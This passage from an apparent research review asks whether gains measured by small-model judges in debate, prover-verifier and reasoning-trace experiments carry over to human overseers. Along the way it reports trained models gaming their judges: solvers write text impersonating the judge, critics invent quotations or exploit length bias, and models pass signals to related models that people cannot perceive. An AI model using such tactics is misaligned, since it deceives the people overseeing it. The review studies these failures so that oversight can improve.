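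In the baseline, the trained model wrote a solution and received more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so six acceptances gave the solver a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Known answers were used only to measure the results.

In the baseline, rewards kept rising while the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the known answers. Avoiding the later drop matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

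This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

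In a similar experiment by another group, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, a weaker model also judged debates about maths. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Better answers from the trained model are therefore not evidence that a judge, human or model, finds its debates easier to judge.

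### When a critic helps a model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested which judges can make use of a critic's help, without doing any training. A stronger model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the judge heard only from the solver.

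The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points under a simpler prompt.

The critic-judge pairs that benefited differed from the others in that their critics were better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and their judges checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. By contrast, when the judge gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, apparently because it relied on the critic instead.

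With only five pairs, this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers that adds maths problems, concludes that debate helps once the weak judge is above a certain level of ability. Nobody has established whether people have a similar threshold, or where it would be.

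### Would people judge the trained debates in the same way?

None of these 2026 experiments with a solver and a critic used human judges, so we can't compare their proxy gains with human gains. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a much more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

Their baseline contains a likely example. Midway through training, nearly all of the solver's answers included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, such as "The judge is convinced". This worked on the model judge, but most people would probably find it suspicious. If so, people would have lost less accuracy than the model in the baseline, and debate would have had less lost accuracy to recover. Debate would then help people less than it helped the proxy, even if it worked as intended.

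People might also gain more than the model judge did. When the judge lost its private reasoning and was limited to fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A person with enough time could look for the quoted line and see that it wasn't there, but someone with 45 seconds might not look and might come to rely on the critic as gpt-oss-20B did.

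The word limit may also affect people and model judges differently. It corrects a model judge's bias toward long text, but a person might prefer a fuller explanation of an error, or might welcome the limit because they have little time. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment did benefit from turns of at most 100 words, but the debaters in that experiment had never trained against a judge.

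## Are the reasoning traces that help small models most also the clearest to people?

Solutions and debate speeches are at least meant for a reader. Much of what reasoning models write is not. Before answering, such a model produces a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), and its training usually rewards only the answer at the end. A weaker reader might still benefit from the trace, in at least four ways:

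- Developers can train a small model on it, so that the small model learns to write something similar.
- A small model can read the first part and continue from there.
- A small model can read the whole trace and check whether it is correct.
- A person can read it, either to understand the answer or to check it.

A trace can be good for one of these and bad for another. A long trace that works through every possibility gives a small model plenty to learn from but may exhaust a human reader. A trace that states the answer early is easy for a small model to continue, because the model can copy the answer, but an early answer doesn't help anyone find a mistake. Legibility training aims only at checking, while most research on traces measures one of the other three.

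### The best training material got the worst ratings

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared how reasoning traces work as training data with how people read them. They trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller model from each family to answer questions about dated facts. Each question lists facts about a person and asks which ones overlap in time, such as who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked for the company TDC.

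The researchers used four kinds of trace. The first was the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, on questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini turned these traces into the second and third kinds, which were summaries of under 100 words and after-the-fact explanations. The fourth came from a fixed template that names the relation between the dates and quotes the relevant facts.

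On the Bosse question, R1 goes through nine other employers, rules out seven by their dates, and then considers why the question uses the singular "employer" when two of them fit. The template trace identifies the relation as "during" and quotes the two facts that answer the question.

To find out which traces people could follow, the researchers recruited 100 participants in four groups of 25. Each group saw only one kind of trace, for the same five questions, and rated it from 1 to 5. The interpretability column below averages the published ratings for six statements about clarity, and the cognitive load column averages those for three statements about workload.

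| Kind of trace | Interpretability (higher is better) | Cognitive load (lower is better) | Accuracy of models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3.39 | 4.59 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.48 | 2.43 | Higher than template |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.50 | Higher than template |
| Template | 4.77 | 2.53 | Lowest |

Three of the four models did best when trained on R1's traces, which were the hardest for people to read, and worst when trained on the traces that were easiest to read. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which did better with another kind of trace than with R1's.

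The difference in ratings is probably real. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, where the same researchers first reported the human study, R1 traces scored significantly worse than template traces on every measure. But the groups' ratings overlapped. The test statistics imply that about a quarter of the time, counting ties as half, a random reader of R1 traces would give a higher interpretability rating than a random reader of template traces.

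### Why unreadable traces might still be good training material

Bhambri and colleagues chart the accuracies for the four kinds of trace. They also give exact figures for models trained on template traces, on answers alone, and on false template traces, which name the wrong relation and quote the wrong fact but still end with the right answer.

| Model | Answers only | Template traces | False template traces |
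|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

All three models did worse with template traces than with no trace, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The two smallest models did better with false traces than with true ones. A false trace would mislead a person who relied on it, so these models learned something different from it than a reader would. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning.

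R1's traces probably help small models because they spell out one comparison of dates after another, and a model trained on them tends to write out such comparisons before it answers. The template traces leave these comparisons out. A person who has the list of facts on the same page can make them easily, so the missing steps don't matter much. Participants gave the template traces 4.72 out of 5 for having no major gaps.

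A readable trace can also be wrong. After training on template traces, Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of its answers right but named the correct relation between the dates only 60% of the time. Its traces were presumably as tidy as the ones people liked, but many contained a false statement.

### What the ratings can't show

None of the rating questions required participants to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is what legibility means here. A trace can be pleasant to read and still be wrong. One of the five questions being explained is which positions Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he sat in the Canadian House of Commons. Two positions fit the dates given, and the dataset counts both as correct. The explanation shown to participants rejects one on the grounds that nobody can sit in the Commons and the Senate at once, which sounds sensible but leaves the answer incomplete. Explanations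 still averaged 4.29 for consistency with the facts across all five questions.

The small models and the people also did different tasks. The models trained on thousands of traces and then answered new questions without help, while each participant read five traces. Nobody gave the R1 traces to a small model to read, or measured how accurately people judged answers with each kind of trace. The study therefore measured neither a proxy gain nor a human gain in the sense used here, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio from it.

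The study also covers only one set of fairly simple questions. When a template can quote the one fact that answers the question, a long trace mostly adds unnecessary reading. On a hard proof, a two-sentence trace would be easy to read but nearly useless for checking, so people might prefer a long one. The study is therefore good evidence that the most useful traces for training can differ from the most readable ones, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

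### Measuring how well a small model can continue a trace

Roytburg and colleagues tested small models that read traces instead of training on them. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each trace after every third sentence, gave a small model the part before each cut, and had it finish the problem. The small models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

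Their main measure is first-order transfer utility. (The name is unrelated to transfer from models to people.) Let μ(x) be the share of problems that the small models get right after reading the first x% of the trace. The measure is the average of μ(x) over n evenly spaced values of x:

first-order transfer utility = (μ(x₁) + μ(x₂) + … + μ(xₙ)) ÷ n

The researchers used 50 values, from 2% to 100%. Here is an invented example with five:

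| Share of the trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's accuracy, reasoner A | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Small model's accuracy, reasoner B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 40% |

Reasoner A has the higher transfer utility, 0.60 versus B's 0.40, because its traces help the small model from early on. But the small model does better with B's traces once it has seen them in full. A person who reads to the end before judging might find B's traces at least as clear as A's.

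More accurate reasoners tended to have lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders, and 0 no relation). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. The tendency is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also relatively accurate, at about 70%, and ranked first and third. The published margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling traces from the same 12 models, so a different set of models could easily give a correlation outside that range.

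Longer traces scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, which is a large problem for drawing conclusions about people. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second and averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, or about 4,000 words, which would take more than 15 minutes to read. Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh and averaged 686 tokens. The contractors who checked grade-school maths solutions had 45 seconds each, and someone in their position would probably do better with Gemma's traces.

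Roytburg and colleagues argue that transfer utility measures more than length. When they controlled for length, the new ranking still correlated at 0.73 with the original across all three subjects. But that figure depends heavily on the logic puzzles. The correlation was only 0.41 within maths and 0.44 within science.

Some of the help also came from partial traces that already stated the answer. When the researchers left all of these out, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth place in maths and from second to ninth in science. A small model that copies an answer gets credit under this measure even if it couldn't follow the reasoning.

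### Why agreement between small models says little about people

The two small models ranked the reasoners similarly by how easy they were to continue, with an average correlation of 0.90. A larger model, OLMo-3-7B, gave similar results. This shows that transfer utility isn't specific to one small model, so researchers can find out which traces small models can use without testing dozens of them.

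Agreement of 0.90 could arise because some traces are clearer to everybody, or because small models share needs that people don't have. The readers are all language models trained on a great deal of similar text, and none of them gets tired or bored partway through a long trace. They can all copy an answer that appears early, and they all did the same task, so anything that inflates the score for one will tend to inflate it for the others. Only a test with people could distinguish between these explanations and show whether people would rank the traces the same way.

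Traces also seem to carry something specific to the model that wrote them. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model continued the traces, reasoners built on Qwen models rose two places on average in maths. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different task, where a judge model reads one model's reasoning and predicts answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2.

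Roytburg and colleagues didn't test transfer utility on people. People only helped validate other parts of the method. For example, two annotators marked where 60 of the traces changed direction, to check a different measure. The researchers say legibility for people could differ and leave the comparison to future work.

### Traces that are easy to continue aren't always easy to check

Oversight depends more on checking reasoning than on continuing it, and Roytburg and colleagues tested whether the two go together for small models. They showed a small model a problem and a complete trace, and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. The wrong traces either contained natural mistakes or were correct traces into which Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error.

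In maths, Phi was clearly better at checking traces from reasoners with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.85 for inserted errors and 0.81 for natural ones, falling to 0.75 and 0.58 after controlling for length. Phi caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's natural mistakes but only 35% of those made by GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate reasoner. On logic puzzles the link was weaker, and for natural errors it almost vanished after controlling for length. On science questions, where the small models were barely better than chance, there was no reliable link, probably because they had too little science knowledge to check the traces.

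Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, was worse at checking maths traces for inserted errors when the traces had high transfer utility (a correlation of −0.61), though it scored below chance on the task overall. Still, Phi and Llama had a correlation of 0.80 on which maths traces were easiest to continue, but differed completely on which were easiest to check. If agreement on continuing traces doesn't carry over to checking them even between two small models, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to checking by people.

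### A study where people liked some of the same traces

Some of the evidence is more positive. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models traces written by other models, with any explicit statement of the answer removed. On medical calculation problems, sharing a trace increased how often different models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, though the answer they agreed on was often wrong.

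Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers then rated traces from four sources. Two sources were single models, and two were ensembles in which two models proposed each short piece of text and a third chose the piece to which it assigned the highest probability. People also gave better ratings to the sources whose traces more often led models to the same answer.

The paper also reports each model's accuracy after reading each kind of trace, which allows a more direct comparison with small models. Without any reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 10% of the problems right and the 7-billion-parameter model got 18%.

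| Source of the trace | People's ratings | Accuracy of 1.5B model | Accuracy of 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ and DAPO propose, GPT-OSS chooses | Higher | 39% | 37% |
| DAPO alone | Higher | 31% | 40% |
| QwQ and GPT-OSS propose, DAPO chooses | Lower | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS alone | Lower | 26% | 44% |

The two sources of traces that people preferred were also the two that helped the smaller model most. Traces from GPT-OSS helped the larger model most, although people rated them poorly. With only 100 problems, many of these differences could be due to chance. But the table doesn't support a general rule in either direction, and it suggests that the answer may depend on the small model.

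The top row is somewhat encouraging because people ranked its text, which a model chose piece by piece, as easier to understand than DAPO's unselected traces. But the other ensemble showed no such benefit, and the two ensembles also differed in which models wrote the text.

These are again clarity ratings from very few people. Pal and colleagues didn't have participants use the traces to solve or check problems, because many participants lacked the medical knowledge. Raters can still call a calculation clear when they are unable to check it.

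### Can a strong model say what people find readable?

Some researchers ask a strong model, instead of human raters, to judge whether a person could follow a trace. The strong model is then also a proxy evaluator, so its ratings need the same validation as a small model's verdicts.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow them. They call this legibility, but it is closer to readability, because they score only traces that reached the right answer. To validate the scores, they first damaged one good chemistry trace by hand to varying degrees and revised Gemini's instructions until the scores matched what they expected. Then they damaged many more traces automatically, for instance by encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language, and scores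 dropped from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%.

This shows that the rater detects gibberish, but not that it can distinguish a clear trace from a tiring one, since the researchers didn't compare its scores with ratings from a group of people. The five reasoning models they tested all scored between 97% and 100%, which leaves little room to rank them.

DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 99.2% on Emmons and colleagues' scale, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants rated R1's traces 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 60% of the way up. The tasks were different, and both results may be right because the two scales measure different things. Emmons and colleagues deliberately don't penalise length or wrong turns, though a reader short of time would care about both. In one of their examples, a trace gives the correct hypotenuse of a triangle, then rejects it by citing "Newton's law of triangles", and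 still gets full marks because a person could follow every word.

A model's ratings can also reflect problems unrelated to how the reasoning model normally writes. In 2025 Jose had GPT-4o grade R1's traces on science questions, and it rated many of them highly illegible. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the test with a different company hosting R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and R1 got more questions right. Nostalgebraist looked over the new traces and found none that were illegible in any meaningful sense. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the original results, and mentioned another complaint, that the grader had given bad scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. A person with little time may find a hard-to-follow trace almost as bad as an illegible one, but a developer would need to fix the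 two problems in different ways.

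## Could related models understand something in a text that people cannot?

A language model's verdict on a text depends on the pattern of internal activity the model produces as it reads. Researchers call this pattern the model's representation of the text. Two readers share a representation, at least partly, when the same features of a text affect both in similar ways. For example, a small model and a person might both find a solution easier to check if it has explicit steps and plain wording. A rewrite that helped one would then help the other.

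The model that writes the text may have more in common with the small model than with a person. The two models may have trained on the same data or started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The text could then contain an encoded signal, information that some models can use but a human reader doesn't perceive. In that case, the small model could gain while people gained nothing.

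### Altered pictures can mislead people too

Some of the best evidence on what people and models share comes from pictures. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model answer wrongly. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial pictures made for vision models would also fool people who saw them for 63 or 71 milliseconds.

The researchers used photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They adjusted the pixels of each photograph until ten vision models classified it as the other member of its pair. They also blurred the models' input to imitate the human eye. People could notice the changes on a screen, but with unlimited time they would generally still recognise a cat as a cat.

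Altered pictures might cause errors just because their quality is worse. To check this, the researchers also showed the 38 participants pictures to which they had added the same alterations upside down. These flipped alterations hardly affected two vision models reserved for testing. Most people made more mistakes with the original alterations than with the flipped ones (22 of 35 people for pets, 23 of 32 for vegetables and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes). The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

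In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the models, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, they chose the answer the alteration was meant to produce significantly more than half the time. The alterations therefore pushed people toward the same particular mistake as the models.

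This bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This difference fits the idea that people resemble models most when they have little time, though people who answered slowly may also have differed in other ways.

Shared features can help people too. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered animal photographs so that a vision model would recognise the right animal more strongly. Sixty-two people saw photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They were right about 75% of the time with the original photographs and up to 84% with the altered ones. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect.

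This is the closest equivalent in vision to training a prover to be legible, because the researchers changed the input to help a model and people improved too. But they used a model trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool, and they note that changes based on ordinary vision models affect people much less.

### Pictures that a model recognises and people don't

In both experiments the altered picture was still recognisably a photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise instead in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same internal activity as a real photograph at a chosen stage of a vision model. The later stages then matched as well, so the model gave both pictures the same label. They call the result a model metamer, a picture that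 is physically different from the photograph but equivalent to it for the model.

People tried to sort the metamers of ten vision models into 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers that matched the original photograph at an early stage of a model. When the match was at one of the last stages, many metamers looked like noise, and people did little better than the 6% expected from guessing, although the models recognised these metamers as well as the original photographs. The same thing happened with two speech-recognition models, when 20 people tried to identify words in metamers of recorded speech.

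The vision result shows that a model can perform well on ordinary inputs and still accept inputs that mean nothing to people. A similar failure in text would be a solution that a small verifier rates as entirely clear but that is useless to a person.

Most other models couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers either. Across many models and stages, the metamers people recognised tended to be the ones other models recognised. So the metamers mostly reflected quirks of one model, rather than something that all models have and people lack. Metamers of a standard speech model carried over somewhat better to other speech models, perhaps because the researchers had given all those models the same simulation of the inner ear. If so, related models can share quirks because they share parts of their design.

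Training on adversarial examples made a model's metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than real photographs or speech. The prover-verifier game is also a form of adversarial training for the verifier, as Kirchner and colleagues point out. Later verifiers learned from more of the sneaky prover's attempts, which may have made them less idiosyncratic. Solutions written for them would then suit people better, which could partly explain why people's accuracy rose over the rounds.

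Among adversarially trained vision models, the ones that were harder to fool didn't have metamers that were significantly more recognisable to people. If verifiers behave similarly, a developer can't assume that text is getting clearer to people just because the verifier is getting harder to fool.

### How much do pictures tell us about text?

Pictures are easier to alter unobtrusively than text. An optimiser can slightly shift each of the thousands of pixels in a photograph, whereas a person can see every changed word. People can also reread a solution in 45 seconds, but they can't look again at a picture that disappears after 63 milliseconds. But a person can see every word of a text without noticing that the choice between two equally natural words is informative. The vision results therefore show that both shared and unshared features are possible, but not how common either is in text.

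In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment similar to the one with metamers, but with sentences. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models gave the sentences. The most advanced model was GPT-2, which is now very old.

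For ordinary sentences taken from Reddit, the models' judgements mostly matched, and the models predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then replaced words one at a time, so that one model rated the new sentence at least as probable as the original while another rated it less probable. People systematically preferred the originals. In a comparison of two altered sentences, GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence.

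Current models are much less likely to make that mistake. But the experiment is another case where agreement on ordinary text did not hold under optimisation.

People and models share something when they read. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas. They then searched about 1.8 million other sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predicted activation and the 250 with the lowest.

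In three new people, the first group of sentences produced a response 85.7% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the second a response 97.5% weaker. In four more people, scanned with a different procedure, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. When the researchers used an optimiser to rewrite sentences instead of choosing existing ones, the rewritten sentences could still raise the response but not lower it. The researchers think this was because many of these sentences resembled lists of words, which their predictor had never been trained on.

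This result suggests that choosing among natural texts is safer than rewriting them freely. If so, people are more likely to benefit when a model picks the best of 16 debate drafts, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, than when a writer is trained at length to satisfy a small model's preferences. But the evidence is indirect for two reasons. The predictor had learned from human brain scans, which a small verifier hasn't. The sentences with the highest predicted brain responses also included "Turin loves me not, nor will," and a strong response doesn't mean that a reader understood the sentence.

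Small models may also be less like people than large ones. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models' internal activity corresponds more closely to human brain activity. But this kind of similarity may not predict what happens when someone optimises a text. In vision and hearing, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a model predicted brain activity and how well people could recognise its metamers.

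### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model, told to love owls, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any reference to owls from the output and trained a "student" model on it, and the student came to prefer owls too.

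The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning. But it depended mainly on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not find it when those weights differed.

They explained this with a theoretical argument. Suppose further training makes the teacher prefer owls by changing its weights slightly. This change affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. When the student trains to imitate those numbers, its weights tend to change in a similar direction, because both models started with the same weights. That change makes the student prefer owls too.

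A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is a positive multiple of

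Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. So the step moves the student toward the teacher whenever their outputs differ at all, even if those outputs are only numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and nothing guarantees a positive overlap.

Blank and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism based on steering vectors, which are fixed patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Telling a teacher model to love cats had much the same effect as adding a particular steering vector, and students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference for cats. They argue that an unrelated student can't use the traces the vector leaves because the same vector can have different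 side effects in different models.

The signal seems to be sparse. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. A reader who doesn't know what the other teachers would have written has no reason to notice these places.

### Shared weights help, but they aren't essential

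More recent experiments have weakened the claim that subliminal learning requires shared weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, on numbers written by teacher models that favoured a particular animal. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and how large the gain was in those cases.

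| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Typical gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
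| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was statistically significant in every row, but usually far weaker between different models. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training so long that the students also got worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect may therefore be smaller in practice.

Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. The researchers made new sequences that kept roughly the teacher's number frequencies but had no meaningful order. These preserved 40–92% of the effect for Pythia and 5–36% for OLMo. A person could find such a difference in frequency with a spreadsheet, but almost certainly not by reading the numbers.

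Subliminal learning can happen with training data other than numbers, and it can pass on more than preferences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight other training tasks, though not for every preference. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models also became better at counting letters, but the effect depended on the exact setup.

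More generally, experiments have shown that a model's text can carry information that other models can use and people don't notice.

### Learning from a text and reading it are different

The students in these experiments picked up a teacher's preference through training, not by reading one text. Blank and colleagues trained their students on 10,000 samples, which changed the students' weights. A small model that only judges a solution has fixed weights. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't show that such a model could find a hidden message in a single solution.

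Blank and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to reading because it involves no training. They gave a Qwen model and an OLMo model steering vectors for ten preferences and emotions, then measured how well each could predict text written under the same steering. The vectors helped most reliably when a model was predicting its own text. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but between two versions of the same OLMo model, the vectors helped in every case.

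So text can contain traces that a closely related model is better able to use. But the researchers supplied the right vector, so the test doesn't show whether a model would find the traces useful without it.

In Roytburg and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model had a modest advantage in continuing maths traces from Qwen-based models. This may be a similar effect in ordinary reading. But the advantage could also come from a familiar style rather than anything hidden from people, just as a person might find an author's tenth solution easier to follow than the first.

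### Did the prover and verifier share an encoded signal?

Both models in the prover-verifier game came from the GPT-4 family, so they may have shared much of their training data. But in the main human test, the verifier was far smaller than the prover, so they can't have had identical weights. The strongest form of subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The verifier also needed information that differed between the prover's correct and incorrect solutions. A teacher's preference for owls can leave traces in everything it writes, but a trace that appeared equally in both kinds of solution would not help the verifier tell them apart.

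Unlike a reader with fixed weights, though, each verifier was trained on thousands of solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so it could have learned to recognise subtle cues. Suppose correct solutions tended to use "thus" while incorrect ones used "so". The verifier could learn to score solutions containing "thus" higher, and the prover would then get a higher reward for writing it. People would see the word but wouldn't know that it affected the score.

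The sneaky role makes such a cue hard to sustain. The sneaky prover also gets a higher reward for writing "thus", and it can put the word in wrong solutions. The next verifier trains on some of those solutions and learns that the word is unreliable. This is a good reason to expect less of this problem in the game than in a system that trains a writer against one small, fixed model.

A cue could survive if it were hard to fake in a wrong solution. For instance, the prover might learn to repeat every quantity in a fixed format that lets a small model compare the solution with the problem. A person could use the same information but might find the repetition tedious and skip it, so the model would gain more even though nothing is hidden.

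People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, which is the best evidence that at least part of the change was useful to people as well as models. If the solutions had improved only in ways that people can't perceive, people's accuracy should have stayed the same.

The human results don't rule out that part of the verifier's gain comes from features only a related model can use. If the verifier gained 20 points from the change in the text and people gained five, the other 15 might come from such features, or from ordinary differences, such as people having less time or less room to improve. Nobody has measured how much the verifier actually gained from the change in the text.

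This question matters more for Khan and colleagues' debates, because GPT-4-Turbo was the debater, selector and judge. But the debates helped people too, so people must have been able to understand much of the useful information, most obviously the verified quotes.

An encoded signal would have been most likely in the pilot run where Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, possibly with the same starting weights. That prover's solutions were hard to read, perhaps because it had learned to write for a closely related model, or perhaps because a strong verifier can handle convoluted working. A verifier of the same size from an unrelated family would help to separate these explanations.

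## Which weaknesses of small models does optimisation exploit?

A text can score well with a small model while doing nothing for a person, even if it contains no encoded signal. Every evaluator makes ordinary mistakes, such as favouring a longer answer or accepting a made-up quotation as real. When a developer picks the outputs that a small model scores highest, some score well because they are good and others because the model overrates them. How much of the gain transfers to human evaluators depends on the proportion of each.

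### Picking the highest score also picks errors

Suppose a strong model writes several drafts and a small model scores each one. We can split the score U into two parts:

U = X + Z

X is the part of the small model's score that comes from features that also help people, such as clear steps, and Z is the part that comes from features that affect only the small model, such as certain phrases. We assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that X has variance 1 and Z has variance s².

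With bell curves, the expected value of X rises in a straight line with U, and the slope is the covariance of X and U divided by the variance of U. The covariance is 1, because Z is unrelated to X, and the variance of U is 1 + s². A draft with score u therefore has an expected X of

u ÷ (1 + s²)

and the expected share of the proxy gain that reaches people is 1 ÷ (1 + s²).

Suppose the small model picks the best of 16 drafts, as in Khan and colleagues' debates. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of U is √(1 + s²), so the proxy gain is 1.77 × √(1 + s²) and the human gain is 1.77 ÷ √(1 + s²).

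| s | Proxy gain | Human gain | Share that reaches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 20% |

These gains are in standard deviations of X, not percentage points of accuracy, so the share isn't exactly the transfer ratio. But a large proxy gain can be misleading, because in the table the proxy with the most error shows the largest gain, yet optimising against it helps people least.

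The share also equals the square of the correlation between the small model's scores and X. At a correlation of 0.71, which would look respectable in a validation study, only half the gain transfers. Picking from more drafts raises the gain in the small model's score and the gain in X proportionally, so the share stays the same. With 1,000 drafts instead of 16, the average maximum score rises from 1.77 to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

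Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They point out that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, more optimisation would always help, though by less than the proxy's score suggests. In their experiments the true score eventually fell, so there must be another problem too.

### How people can end up worse off

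The features that raise the small model's score may be bad for people. Extra paragraphs, for example, might raise the score but use up a hurried reader's 45 seconds. Suppose each unit of Z reduces the benefit to people by c units. The expected share becomes (1 − cs²) ÷ (1 + s²). With s = 2 and c = 0.25, best-of-16 selection produces no expected benefit for people. With c = 0.5, the expected benefit to people falls by 0.79, while the small model's score still rises by 3.95.

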